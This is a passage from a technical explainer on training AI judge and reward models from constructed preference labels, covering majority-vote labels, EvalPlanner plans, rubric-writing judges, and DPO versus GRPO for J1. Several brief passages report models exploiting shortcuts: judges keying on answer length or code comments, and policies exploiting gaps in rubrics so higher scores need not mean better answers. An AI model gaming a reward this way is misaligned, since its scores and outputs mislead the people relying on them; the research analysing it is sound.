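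Lin and colleagues therefore also looked at the reasoning. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, they preferred the later judge's reasoning in 55% of cases and the earlier judge's in 10%. In one printed case, an answer describes a red bus in a photo as blue. In round one, the judge describes both answers as accurate and picks the correct one for being "more detailed and engaging". By round three, it cites the other answer's colour error as the reason. Twenty examples are too few to show how common this improvement was.

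### Why did majority answers beat gold answers?

The questions with short answers came from datasets that already had gold answers, so Lin and colleagues could train one series of judges on pairs in which the better answer matched the gold answer, and another on pairs in which it matched the majority answer. Surprisingly, the second series did better even though the majority is sometimes wrong, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and 9.5% on MMRB's visual questions.

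Majority labels worked better than gold labels partly because they produced more training data. The judge agreed with them more often, so more pairs passed the filter in each round. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority set down to the size of the gold set, its advantage shrank but did not disappear, so something besides data volume must also contribute.

They suggest that a correct label doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In their example, one answer miscopies a row of digits in an image. The judge correctly picks the other answer, but it praises that answer's description of the font and layout and never mentions the copying error. However, majority pairs go through the same verdict filter, which could let through the same kind of trace. The example doesn't explain why this would happen less often with majority pairs.

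A simpler possibility is that majority voting helps partly by removing questions that are too hard for the model. If five or more of 16 attempts agree, the model usually has some grasp of the question and can explain why another answer is wrong. With gold labels, a pair can come from a question the model answered correctly only once in 16 tries, and the judge, which starts as the same model, will often have to guess. One could test this explanation by applying the same agreement threshold to the gold pairs.

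If most attempts share an error, the label is wrong, and the judge will tend to agree with it because it has the same weakness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines an extreme version of this in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, replacing correct answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models could still generalise to new problems when nearly all the labels were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. The experiment trained models to solve problems, not to judge answers, but it gives some reason for caution about wrong majorities in a Llama-based judge.

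### When the worse answer isn't worse

An altered instruction can be so close to the original that a good answer to one is also a good answer to the other. This seems to have happened with the percentage question from the first section, where the two answers are nearly identical.

How often the verdict filter removes a bad label depends on the kind of error and on how many attempts the judge gets and must get right. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed and the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time. With one attempt per pair, the filter keeps 80% of the correctly labelled pairs and 20% of the mislabelled ones, so mislabelled pairs fall to under 3% of the training set. With up to 15 independent attempts, nearly every pair eventually produces a matching verdict, and the share returns to almost 10%. If the judge instead gets one attempt with the answers in each order and must match the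 label both times, the share drops below 1%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so extra attempts have less effect than this. Pairs of equally good answers are harder to remove, because the judge has no consistent preference that could contradict the label. Any trace that passes must then base its verdict on a trivial difference.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their 20,582 labels a human reader would accept. Checks on other constructed pairs have found widely varying rates of agreement with the labels. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8's comparisons of the paired answers matched one kind of label 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder.

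A high pass rate can also come from a lenient check. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) describes pairs of possible actions on a web page, labeled from recorded browsing sessions. A strong teacher model judged each pair five times, and the researchers dropped a pair only if all five judgments contradicted its label. They dropped 179 of 10,000 pairs and reported a pass rate of 98.21%. But if the teacher had answered at random, all five judgments would have contradicted the label for only about one pair in 32, giving a pass rate of about 97%. The reported pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

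Constructed labels don't need to be perfect to compete with the alternatives, which also contain errors. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), labels from a language-model judge matched human labels on 68% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. People also disagree with each other about such pairs, so not all of the other 32% are mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the error rates of public preference datasets at about 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% for UltraFeedback and nearly 50% in the worst case.

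Reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error in their training labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of human-labelled pairs before training, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports a gradual decline under random label errors.

But accuracy can hide a change in what the model relies on. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between an answer's length and its score grew from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of swapped labels rose to 50%, the point at which labels hold no information. These experiments used scalar reward models, and a judge that writes out its reasoning may respond differently. Constructed labels are also more likely to be wrong when the altered instruction stays close to the original or the question is ambiguous. Because these errors aren't random, a judge could learn a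 consistent mistake from them.

### When the worse answer is too easy to recognise

The opposite failure occurs when the label is correct but the judge can predict it without assessing the answers, for instance by noticing which one is off topic. *Anyprefer* (2025), a system for generating preference data, guards against this with a guideline that the worse answer should "not wander off the topic or diverge in too many aspects".

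Style can also reveal which answer is worse. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that one public dataset of coding preferences often contains pairs that differ only in whether the code has inline comments. A judge trained on such pairs could learn to look for comments without checking whether the code works. Answers written by different models also tend to differ in phrasing and level of detail. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) therefore includes right and wrong solutions from the same model, which look alike, so that the judge has to find the flaw in the reasoning.

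Another remedy is to change one quality at a time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) prompts a model to make an answer much worse in one named respect while preserving everything else. This gives the judge fewer irrelevant differences to learn from if the model follows the instruction, but the skyline example above shows that it may not.

Another problem is that inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four steps with wrong ones, and followed each wrong step with a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step.

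They then gave the models unfinished solutions that stopped just after an error. On Sudoku, a Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a version of it trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, the same comparison gave 83% and 20% for a Gemma model. The gap was smaller for the Qwen model, at 100% and 78%.

The inserted errors appeared fairly realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 random insertions at each of 100 places where a model had gone wrong, and these reproduced between 95% and 99% of the original errors exactly, depending on the model. They conclude that context makes the difference. A model makes a natural error where it rates the wrong step as likely, so it will probably accept that step when it checks the work, whereas an inserted error can appear where the model would never have made it.

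A self-taught judge that comes from the same model as the answers could therefore become good at finding planted errors and still miss the model's usual ones. The evidence is indirect, since these were small models correcting a single solution, whereas a judge comparing two answers can use one to check the other. The vision-language judge's hallucination score also rose from 0.304 to 0.514 on a benchmark that Lin and colleagues didn't build, so practice on planted errors can help with other errors to some extent.

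### How different should the two answers be?

Making the two answers more alike removes shortcuts, but it also makes wrong labels more likely. Research on training policies tends to favour pairs with clear differences. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared training on three sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by the gap between the scores a language model had given the two answers. On one measure of instruction following, the result was 83.2 for gaps of at least three points, 82.9 for gaps of two, and 80.9 for gaps of one. The paper attributes the difference to scoring errors, which can easily reverse the order of two answers with similar scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also found that DPO worked better on pairs with large gaps.

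These results don't transfer directly to judges. An obvious contrast between two answers can help train a policy because it shows the direction of improvement, but a judge has to rank answers that are close in quality, particularly once the policy has improved. A judge also learns little from repeated easy comparisons. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) compared every poor tutoring reply with every acceptable one, which produced 52,540 pairs, many of them trivial. It included only a sample of these in its final training set of 11,346 pairs, so that they wouldn't dominate the set.

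A mixture of near misses and clearer contrasts seems the most sensible choice. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses both in a benchmark for judges that assess whole sequences of agent actions. The benchmark includes difficult pairs matched in style, so that length and similar cues don't reveal the better sequence. A separate judge then compares the two sequences in each pair, and the researchers discard any pair on which it disagrees with the label. Two human annotators also check some of the pairs independently.

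## Can a judge write its own evaluation plan or rubric?

A widely used judging prompt from Zheng and colleagues lists the same criteria for comparing two answers, whatever the user asked for: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. These criteria are reasonable for an essay but poor for a proof, because one false step invalidates a proof however detailed it is. Suppose a judge scores two proofs out of five on each of accuracy, clarity and detail, then adds up the scores. A long, polished proof with one false step might get 3, 5 and 5, and beat a short, correct proof that got 5, 3 and 2 by 13 points to 10.

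Checking every line would be enough to judge the proof, but it helps little with an essay, which can be dull or miss the question without containing a false sentence. Similarly, GPT-4 judged answers to the ten math questions from the first section much better when it was prompted to solve the problem first, an instruction that makes no sense for a travel blog post.

Users ask for too many different things for anyone to write a separate judging prompt for each kind of task. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Saha, Li and colleagues at Meta trained a judge called EvalPlanner to write its own evaluation procedure for each instruction.

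### A plan, its execution and a verdict

EvalPlanner's output has three parts. The evaluation plan z sets out steps for assessing any answer to the instruction, the execution e applies those steps to the two answers, and the verdict y names the better one. For an instruction x and answers a and b, the probability of a verdict is

p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e p(z | x) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(y | e, z, x, a, b)

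The first factor is the chance that the judge writes a particular plan after reading only the instruction. The second is the chance of a particular execution, given that plan and both answers. The third is the chance that the judge reaches verdict y, given the instruction, both answers, the plan and the execution. Plans and executions are hidden variables because the training data contain a correct verdict but no correct plan or execution. The formula therefore sums over every combination of plan and execution that could lead to the verdict.

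Suppose a user asks for a 50-word summary. Answer A keeps to the limit and answer B runs to 80 words. In 60% of cases, the judge writes a plan that includes a word count, and it picks A in 90% of its executions of that plan. Under its other plans, it picks A in 55%. Its overall chance of picking A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 76%. The judge could improve by writing the better plan more often or by executing its plans more reliably.

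Nobody computes the full sum in practice. When Saha and colleagues test the judge, it writes one plan and one execution.

The first factor leaves out the two answers because a judge that has already read them can form a preference and then pick criteria to justify it. Saha and colleagues therefore show the seed model only the instruction when it writes the first set of plans.

The safeguard is weaker after training, because the finished judge sees the instruction and both answers before it writes its plan. Its first factor is therefore strictly p(z | x, a, b). The plans in the second round of training data are also written after seeing the answers, since they come from the judge's own complete traces. Training on plans written without the answers probably keeps the later ones general, and the printed examples look general, but the set-up doesn't guarantee this.

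### From 40 traces to training pairs

The training data include 17,588 of the altered-instruction pairs that Wang and colleagues made from WildChat and 4,141 pairs from the MATH dataset of competition problems. For the MATH pairs, Mixtral wrote several solutions to each problem, which were marked right or wrong against the correct answers. Saha and colleagues use 5,000 pairs, half from each source, for the first round of training and keep the rest for the second.

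For each instruction, the model writes five plans. It then executes each plan eight times, four with the answers in one order and four with them swapped, for a total of 40 traces. A trace is correct if its verdict matches the known label.

For each combination of plan and order, a program pairs every right trace with every wrong one for DPO. If three of the four executions are right, this gives three pairs; an even split gives four, and a unanimous result gives none. One instruction can therefore supply at most 40 pairs (five plans, two orders, four pairs each).

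Training has three stages:

1. The seed model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, learns the format through supervised fine-tuning on one right trace per instruction.
2. DPO trains the resulting model on the pairs from the first 5,000 instructions.
3. The improved judge writes new plans and executions for the remaining instructions, and a second round of DPO trains it on those.

Each stage continues from the model before it, whereas Wang and colleagues went back to the seed model every round.

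The pairing rule has an odd consequence. For a right trace (z, e⁺, y⁺) and a wrong one (z, e⁻, y⁻), the DPO loss depends on the difference

log [π(z, e⁺, y⁺) / π₀(z, e⁺, y⁺)] − log [π(z, e⁻, y⁻) / π₀(z, e⁻, y⁻)]

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Each logarithm splits into a part for the plan and a part for everything after it. Both traces share the same plan, so log [π(z) / π₀(z)] appears in both terms and cancels. The loss then gives the model no direct reason to prefer one plan over another.

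A plan produces no pairs if it always leads to the right verdict or always leads to the wrong one, even though comparing these two kinds of plan would reveal the most about good planning. Pairing a right trace from one plan with a wrong trace from another would train the plans directly. Saha and colleagues describe their pairs as differing in both plan and execution, so their code may work this way, but their printed formula doesn't. If the formula is accurate, only the fine-tuning stage trains the plans directly, and DPO changes them only as a side effect of changing the model's weights.

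### The Phoenix

In the printed example, a short text describes The Phoenix, a French pub by the river with low customer ratings and prices above $30. The user wants two attributes from the text, "name" and "eatType", and no other output. Answer A gives both but adds the location and price range, while Answer B gives only the two requested attributes.

The judge's plan has three steps, which check that each answer contains the requested attributes, that the values match the text, and that nothing is extra or missing. The plan also includes a reference answer, which lists the eatType as "French pub".

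In step one of the execution, the judge notes that A lists four attributes and B lists two. In step two, it marks both answers down for writing "pub" without "French". In step three, it counts A's extra attributes against A, and it then picks B.

The verdict is right, so the verdict filter would keep this plan, but the plan contains a mistake. "Pub" is the natural value for a type of eating place, and "French" more likely describes the food. The mistake didn't affect the verdict here because both answers had the same value. If only one of them had said "French pub", the same plan could have led the judge to the wrong verdict.

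Other printed plans show how much the procedure changes with the task. For a geometry problem, the plan works out the missing angle, 76 degrees, and lists criteria for checking an answer against it. For a function that splits a string of nested parentheses into groups, the plan contains test inputs with their expected outputs. One test requires an error for unbalanced parentheses, which the user never asked for, so a correct function could fail it.

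### How much do the plans help?

To find out what each component adds, Saha and colleagues trained several versions of the judge from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 2,500 MATH problems. The table gives each version's RewardBench scores in percent.

| Version | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Seed model | 84.0 |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2 |
| Plans limited to a list of criteria | 83.9 |
| Plans limited to verification questions | 84.8 |
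| Free plans, fine-tuning only | 86.8 |
| Free plans, fine-tuning and DPO | 90.5 |

Free plans beat a list of criteria by 2.9 points. The two limited versions evidently had no DPO either, since the comparison uses the free-plan score after fine-tuning but before DPO. But the training problems were all mathematics, where a list of criteria works poorly, so the gap might be smaller for a judge trained on everyday requests.

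The judge with free plans also scored only 0.6 points higher than a judge that writes no reasoning, and DPO added another 3.7 points. If DPO barely changes the plans, as the printed formula implies, most of EvalPlanner's improvement came from learning to carry them out.

Sampling more traces helped too. Going from three plans to five, with four executions each, raised the score from 88.8 to 89.3. Doubling the executions to eight raised it to 90.5. Doubling the executions also allows up to four times as many training pairs, so these results don't show that executions matter more than plans.

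A separate comparison on the mixed data tested whether iteration helps. One round of DPO scored 92.3 with 5,000 pairs and only 92.5 with all 22,000. Splitting the 22,000 pairs over two rounds, with the improved judge writing the traces for the second, raised the score by 1.4 points to 93.9. The size of that gain is uncertain because each figure comes from one training run. The 5,000-pair result is still impressive, since Wang and colleagues' judge scored 90.0 with about 20,000 pairs.

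Plans should help most when an instruction contains several requirements that a judge might forget. To test this, Saha and colleagues built FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs in which one answer meets every constraint in the instruction and the other doesn't. The same model wrote both answers, so their style is little help in choosing between them. Position-consistent accuracy rose from 44.4% for the Llama-3.1 seed model to 56.6% for EvalPlanner, and from 52.2% to 65.4% with Llama-3.3. Wang and colleagues' judge scored 46.8%. These results are consistent with a benefit from planning, but EvalPlanner also used DPO and mathematics data, which the earlier judge didn't.

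### Principles from preference data

Other research groups have trained judges to write criteria, usually with more outside help. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reads the instruction and all the answers, then writes principles, which are criteria for that case. It then criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10.

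The final scores are the training signal for both the principles and the critiques. In the first stage, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes traces for pairs from existing preference datasets, including the human preferences in HelpSteer2. A filter keeps the traces that score the preferred answer highest, and the judge, built on Google's Gemma-2-27B, learns to reproduce them. In the second stage, the judge trains with GRPO and receives a reward of 1 when its own scores pick out the preferred answer and −1 otherwise. DeepSeek-GRM's training therefore needs human preferences and a stronger model. EvalPlanner's training uses neither, though it does use MATH's gold answers.

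The larger model often failed to reach the right verdict, so Liu and colleagues also gave it hints about which answer was better, much as STaR reveals the correct answer. With hints, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, particularly on reasoning tasks. Even so, dropping the traces produced with hints lowered the fine-tuned judge's average score from 68.8 to 68.0.

Liu and colleagues expected voting to benefit from the way principles vary from one sample to the next. Adding up the scores from eight samples raised the average from 69.9 to 70.6 with principles, and from 67.5 to 68.0 without them. Varied principles therefore made little difference to the gain from voting, at least when the gain is measured from a single trace made from the judge's most likely words.

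### Rubrics for chat, solutions for mathematics

The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies each task as reasoning or chat. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. For chat tasks, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion, explains the weights, and assesses both answers against the rubric. The prompt includes the answers from the start, so the judge can read them before it chooses its criteria.

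RM-R1 first learns to write rubrics from about 8,700 traces by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models were given the answer that was supposed to win and wrote a justification for it. RM-R1 is then trained with GRPO on labels from preference datasets, with a reward that depends only on the verdict. Another version starts from a model that has already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and skips the training on traces.

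With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning without rubrics raised the RewardBench score from 85.8 to 89.5. Prompting the judge to write rubrics or solutions raised the score to 90.1, and having it classify the task first raised the score to 90.8. Most of that last gain came from reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 94.2 to 96.3. This supports the idea that essays and proofs need different procedures, but the effect is small compared with that of the training itself. Adding the traces from stronger models raised the score to 91.4.

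### A rubric writer that nobody trains

In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) start with a document, such as a medical article, and use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for everything else, without preference labels or a stronger model. The model reads the document and writes a question and a reference answer. It then answers the question up to 32 times without seeing the document, and writes a rubric with access to the document and all the answers.

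The rubric has at most five criteria. Each has a weight w and, where possible, a correct answer copied from the document. The model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion, and the answer's score is the weighted average

s = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

If accuracy has a weight of 3 and clarity a weight of 1, an answer rated 2 for accuracy and 1 for clarity scores (6 + 1) / 4 = 1.75. DPO then trains the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, leaving out pairs that differ in length by more than 100 words.

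This training teaches the model to write better answers but not better rubrics, so the method relies on the document to make judging easier than answering. To check the scores, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write its own rubrics and rank the same answers to the health questions. Its rankings correlated only weakly with the model's (0.34). But in 85% of the training pairs, GPT-4o-mini also ranked the chosen answer at least as high as the rejected one, compared with 82% when the model wrote its rubrics without the document. So the document helped a little, and a poor ranking can still give useful pairs if training uses only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers.

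The rubrics were also fairly generic. Relevance, accuracy and clarity made up about two-thirds of the criteria for the health questions, so the rubrics look rather like a fixed judging prompt with some facts added.

The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What trains the writer of the criteria | Preference labels from existing datasets | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | Its own traces with right verdicts | No | No |
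| DeepSeek-GRM | Filtered traces, then reward for the verdict | Yes, some from people | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
| RM-R1 | Traces justifying a known label, then reward for the verdict | Yes | o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Huang and colleagues | Nothing | No | No |

Other recent work on learned rubrics mostly relies on some outside source of truth. According to *SCOPE* (2026), which trains a model with rubrics and no outside labels, earlier methods train the rubric writer on correctness labels or preference data, or have an existing model write the rubrics. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) combines self-written rubrics with correctness labels. A model proposes criteria for good reasoning and earns reward when its reasoning meets them, but it also gets 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The gold answer limits how much the model can gain from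 easy criteria. Open-ended tasks have no gold answer to provide that limit, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that policies can exploit gaps in a rubric, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer.

### Does the plan decide the verdict?

A judge that lists criteria before giving a verdict might have reached the same verdict without them. Chen and colleagues say that RM-R1 faithfully follows its rubrics, and their evidence is a case about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A only lists eleven symptoms, while answer B explains seven. The judge's rubric gives accuracy 40% of the weight. The judge picks B, partly because A includes skin lesions and vision loss, which it calls untypical of the disease.

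The verdict agrees with the rubric, but it also depended on a medical claim in the execution. If the judge had believed that A's list was accurate, the same weights could have favoured A. The medical claim is doubtful, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

A better test is to change the criteria, most simply by removing them, and see what happens to the verdicts. Without principles, DeepSeek-GRM's average over its benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5, and its RewardBench score fell from 86.0 to 82.0. Huang and colleagues found that their trained model did slightly worse when it graded without rubrics. These results show that writing criteria helps somewhat, but the content of the criteria may not be the reason, because a judge that writes no principles also reasons less before its verdict.

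Liu and colleagues also gave judges different principles for the same answers. They had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each case, kept the principles from attempts whose scores matched the known label, and gave these to several judges. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category and on a set of answers to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit.

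| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | Checkable requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Its own, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o's, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Its own | 78.3 | 59.8 |
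| DeepSeek-GRM | GPT-4o's, filtered | 77.0 | 58.5 |

Principles can affect verdicts. Gemma's accuracy on Chat Hard rose by almost nine points with the filtered principles, so at least that share of its verdicts must have changed. The other changes in accuracy are much smaller, but many verdicts may still have changed. If new principles correct 10% of the verdicts and spoil another 10%, accuracy stays the same.

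The filtered principles had an unfair advantage because Liu and colleagues selected them using the test's correct answers. DeepSeek-GRM's unfiltered principles raised GPT-4o's scores by about two points over using none. But DeepSeek-GRM wrote them after reading both answers, so they may have revealed which answer it preferred. Since DeepSeek-GRM was the more accurate judge on these tests, GPT-4o could have scored higher by following that preference.

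GPT-4o's results with its own filtered principles also suggest that much of the verdict depends on how the judge applies them. If the principles alone determined the verdict, those from a successful attempt should lead GPT-4o back to the right one. It was right about 56% of the time on the checkable requirements, so with four independent attempts it would succeed at least once on 96% of the cases. The true share must be lower because real attempts are not independent, but accuracy with the filtered principles was only 57.5%, which would be hard to explain if the principles determined the verdict.

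"Check that the answer stays under 100 words" is an excellent principle, but the judge still has to count the words to apply it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes fails to follow principles that involve calculation or pattern matching.

Giving the judge the correct answer has a far larger effect. On a set of tasks with verifiable answers, including the checkable requirements, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when it was given a reference answer. So a correct solution in the plan could probably determine the verdict on a math problem. But EvalPlanner and RM-R1 have to write that solution themselves, so it's only as reliable as their mathematics.

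A stricter test would keep the answers fixed and edit only the plan, much as Sun and colleagues edited an answer to see whether the judge's reasoning changed. In the example of The Phoenix, one could delete the check for extra attributes and see whether the judge still picks B. It probably should still pick B, because the user asked for only two attributes. A judge that followed its plan exactly would be easier to audit, but every mistake in the plan, including the one about the French pub, would carry over into its verdict.

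## Does reinforcement learning make better judges than copying correct judgments?

Suppose a judge writes eight traces about a pair of answers, and six end in the right verdict. Supervised fine-tuning copies only those six, while DPO and GRPO also learn from the two that failed, which are evidence of how the judge goes wrong. In most direct comparisons this gives a more accurate judge, but the size of the gain varies a lot with the starting model and the benchmark.

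### What wrong traces add

*Generative Reward Models*, by Mahan, Phung and colleagues, gives an example of the difference. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", while answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama judge picks B because B gives more detail. After DPO, the judge still criticizes A for lacking depth, but it picks A because the user asked for two species.

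That correct trace contains a poor argument (A is too short) and a good one (B names three species). Fine-tuning on it makes both arguments more likely. If DPO pairs it with a wrong trace that also contains the argument about A's length, the effect of that argument largely cancels, so training mostly affects the argument about species.

For a right trace t⁺ and a wrong trace t⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(t⁺)/π₀(t⁺)) − log(π(t⁻)/π₀(t⁻))])

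where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. Only the relative change counts. Doubling the probability of the right trace and halving that of the wrong one lowers the loss exactly as much as halving the right trace and cutting the wrong one to an eighth. DPO can therefore make a right trace less likely than before, as long as the wrong one falls further.

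Only DPO improved the judge on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the training labels. The gap was similar on RewardBench, which was not used in training. DPO raised the judge's score there from 77.8% to 81.9%, while three rounds of copying correct judgments ended at 77.1%. When the training pairs came from mathematics, code and logic, DPO raised the score on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 76.6% to 87.2% but lowered it on the other categories from 78.0% to 75.0%.

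Mahan and colleagues also tried copying traces from other models, since better traces might improve the results. After one round of training on GPT-4's traces, the judge's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 62.9%, lower than the untrained judge's. Two more rounds on the judge's own traces raised it to 71.7%. Starting instead with traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave 70.5% after the first round, but the judge's RewardBench score then fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over the next two rounds.

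Mahan and colleagues trained a judge to copy reasoning traces that had been written with the correct verdict as a hint. It matched DPO on UltraFeedback but scored below the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect that it learned to reproduce reasoning it would not have written itself, and that this reasoning failed on unfamiliar pairs.

The gap between copying and DPO can be much larger. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares the two using the same legal preference data and training settings. Copying added 3.5 and 1.9 points on two benchmarks, while DPO added 15.9 and 35.3.

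### One GRPO group, step by step

DPO works through pairs of traces that researchers collected before training began, whereas in GRPO the judge writes new traces at every step. The usual version of GRPO divides the difference between a trace's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation, which gives the trace's advantage. With six right verdicts out of eight and a reward of 1 or 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. The advantages are

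right trace: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58

wrong trace: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73

Each wrong trace gets three times the weight of a right one, because there are a third as many wrong traces. If only two of the eight verdicts are right, the weights reverse and each right trace gets +1.73, so a rare success on a hard pair has a large effect on the model.

This helps when the constructed label is correct but does harm when it is wrong. Suppose the label is reversed and six of the eight traces pick the better answer. GRPO then makes those six less likely and gives the two mistaken traces the large positive advantage. If all eight pick the better answer, they all get a reward of 0 and every advantage is zero, so the wrong label does no harm.

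Unanimous groups also waste computation, and they become more common as judges improve. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its traces are independent, 77% of groups of five will be unanimous. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a similar figure in practice: all traces chose the same side in 78% of groups. The judge in that paper also scores each answer's helpfulness, and its reward falls as the scores move away from target values, so traces with the same verdict can still get different rewards. A self-taught judge can't use this method directly, because its constructed labels only rank the two answers.

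Another option is to remove the easy pairs beforehand. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the human-labelled HelpSteer3 dataset and dropped every pair on which all eight of the seed model's verdicts matched the label. This left 13,236 pairs for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but 10,340 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

### Two rewards for J1

*J1*, which Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta released in May 2025, applies GRPO to constructed labels, using the roughly 22,000 synthetic pairs that Saha and colleagues built for EvalPlanner. The seed models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The judge writes five traces for each input at a temperature of 1.0, and each pair appears in both orders within the same batch.

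The correctness reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The consistency reward is 1 only if the judge gets the pair right in both orders. The table shows the average rewards four imaginary judges would earn.

| Judge | Correctness reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "A" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Understands half of the pairs and guesses on the rest | 0.75 | 0.625 |
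| Always picks the longer answer, which is better in 70% of pairs | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A judge that always outputs "A" earns as much as a guesser under the correctness reward and nothing under the consistency reward. Neither reward adds a penalty for preferring the longer answer.

The consistency reward also directs training towards the order in which the judge is weaker. For example, a judge might be right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% when it comes second. If its traces in the two orders are independent, it earns an average consistency reward of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Raising its accuracy by ten points in the weaker order would add 0.08 to that average, while the same gain in the stronger order would add 0.04. Under the correctness reward, either improvement would add 0.05.

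Neither reward helps if every trace says "A", because GRPO then has no differences to learn from.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared these options in models with 8 billion parameters. The main J1 models use the correctness reward with both orders of each pair in the training data, and the consistency reward is used only in this comparison. PPE Correctness is a set of pairs with checkable answers. All figures are percentages.

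| 8B judge | PPE Correctness, one order | PPE Correctness, position-consistent | Flips or ties | JudgeBench, position-consistent | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| EvalPlanner | 53.0 | 37.3 | 25.7 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| J1, one order per pair | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1, both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1, consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
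| J1, single answers | – | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

On PPE Correctness, training on both orders barely changed how often the verdict flipped when the answers swapped places. The consistency reward cut the flip rate from 36.8% to 28.7%, but ordinary accuracy didn't improve. Some former flips became correct in both orders and others became wrong in both. The share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders rose from about 24% to 27%.

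Later judges have kept the idea. *MJ1* (2026), a judge for images and text, writes 32 traces, swaps the answers in a copy of each, and redoes only the evaluation and scores in the copies. All 64 results then form one group. Without such measures, judges trained by reinforcement learning can remain very sensitive to the order of the answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved the accuracy of one reasoning judge, RRM-7B, from 75.8% to 29.6% on a set of instruction-following pairs. For a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, the largest change was about 12 percentage points.

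### Learning to score one answer from pairs

A judge that sees only one answer at a time can't favour an answer because it comes first or second. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge without any scores to learn from. They split each pair of answers into two prompts, and the judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed. If the better answer got the higher score, the judge received a reward of 1.

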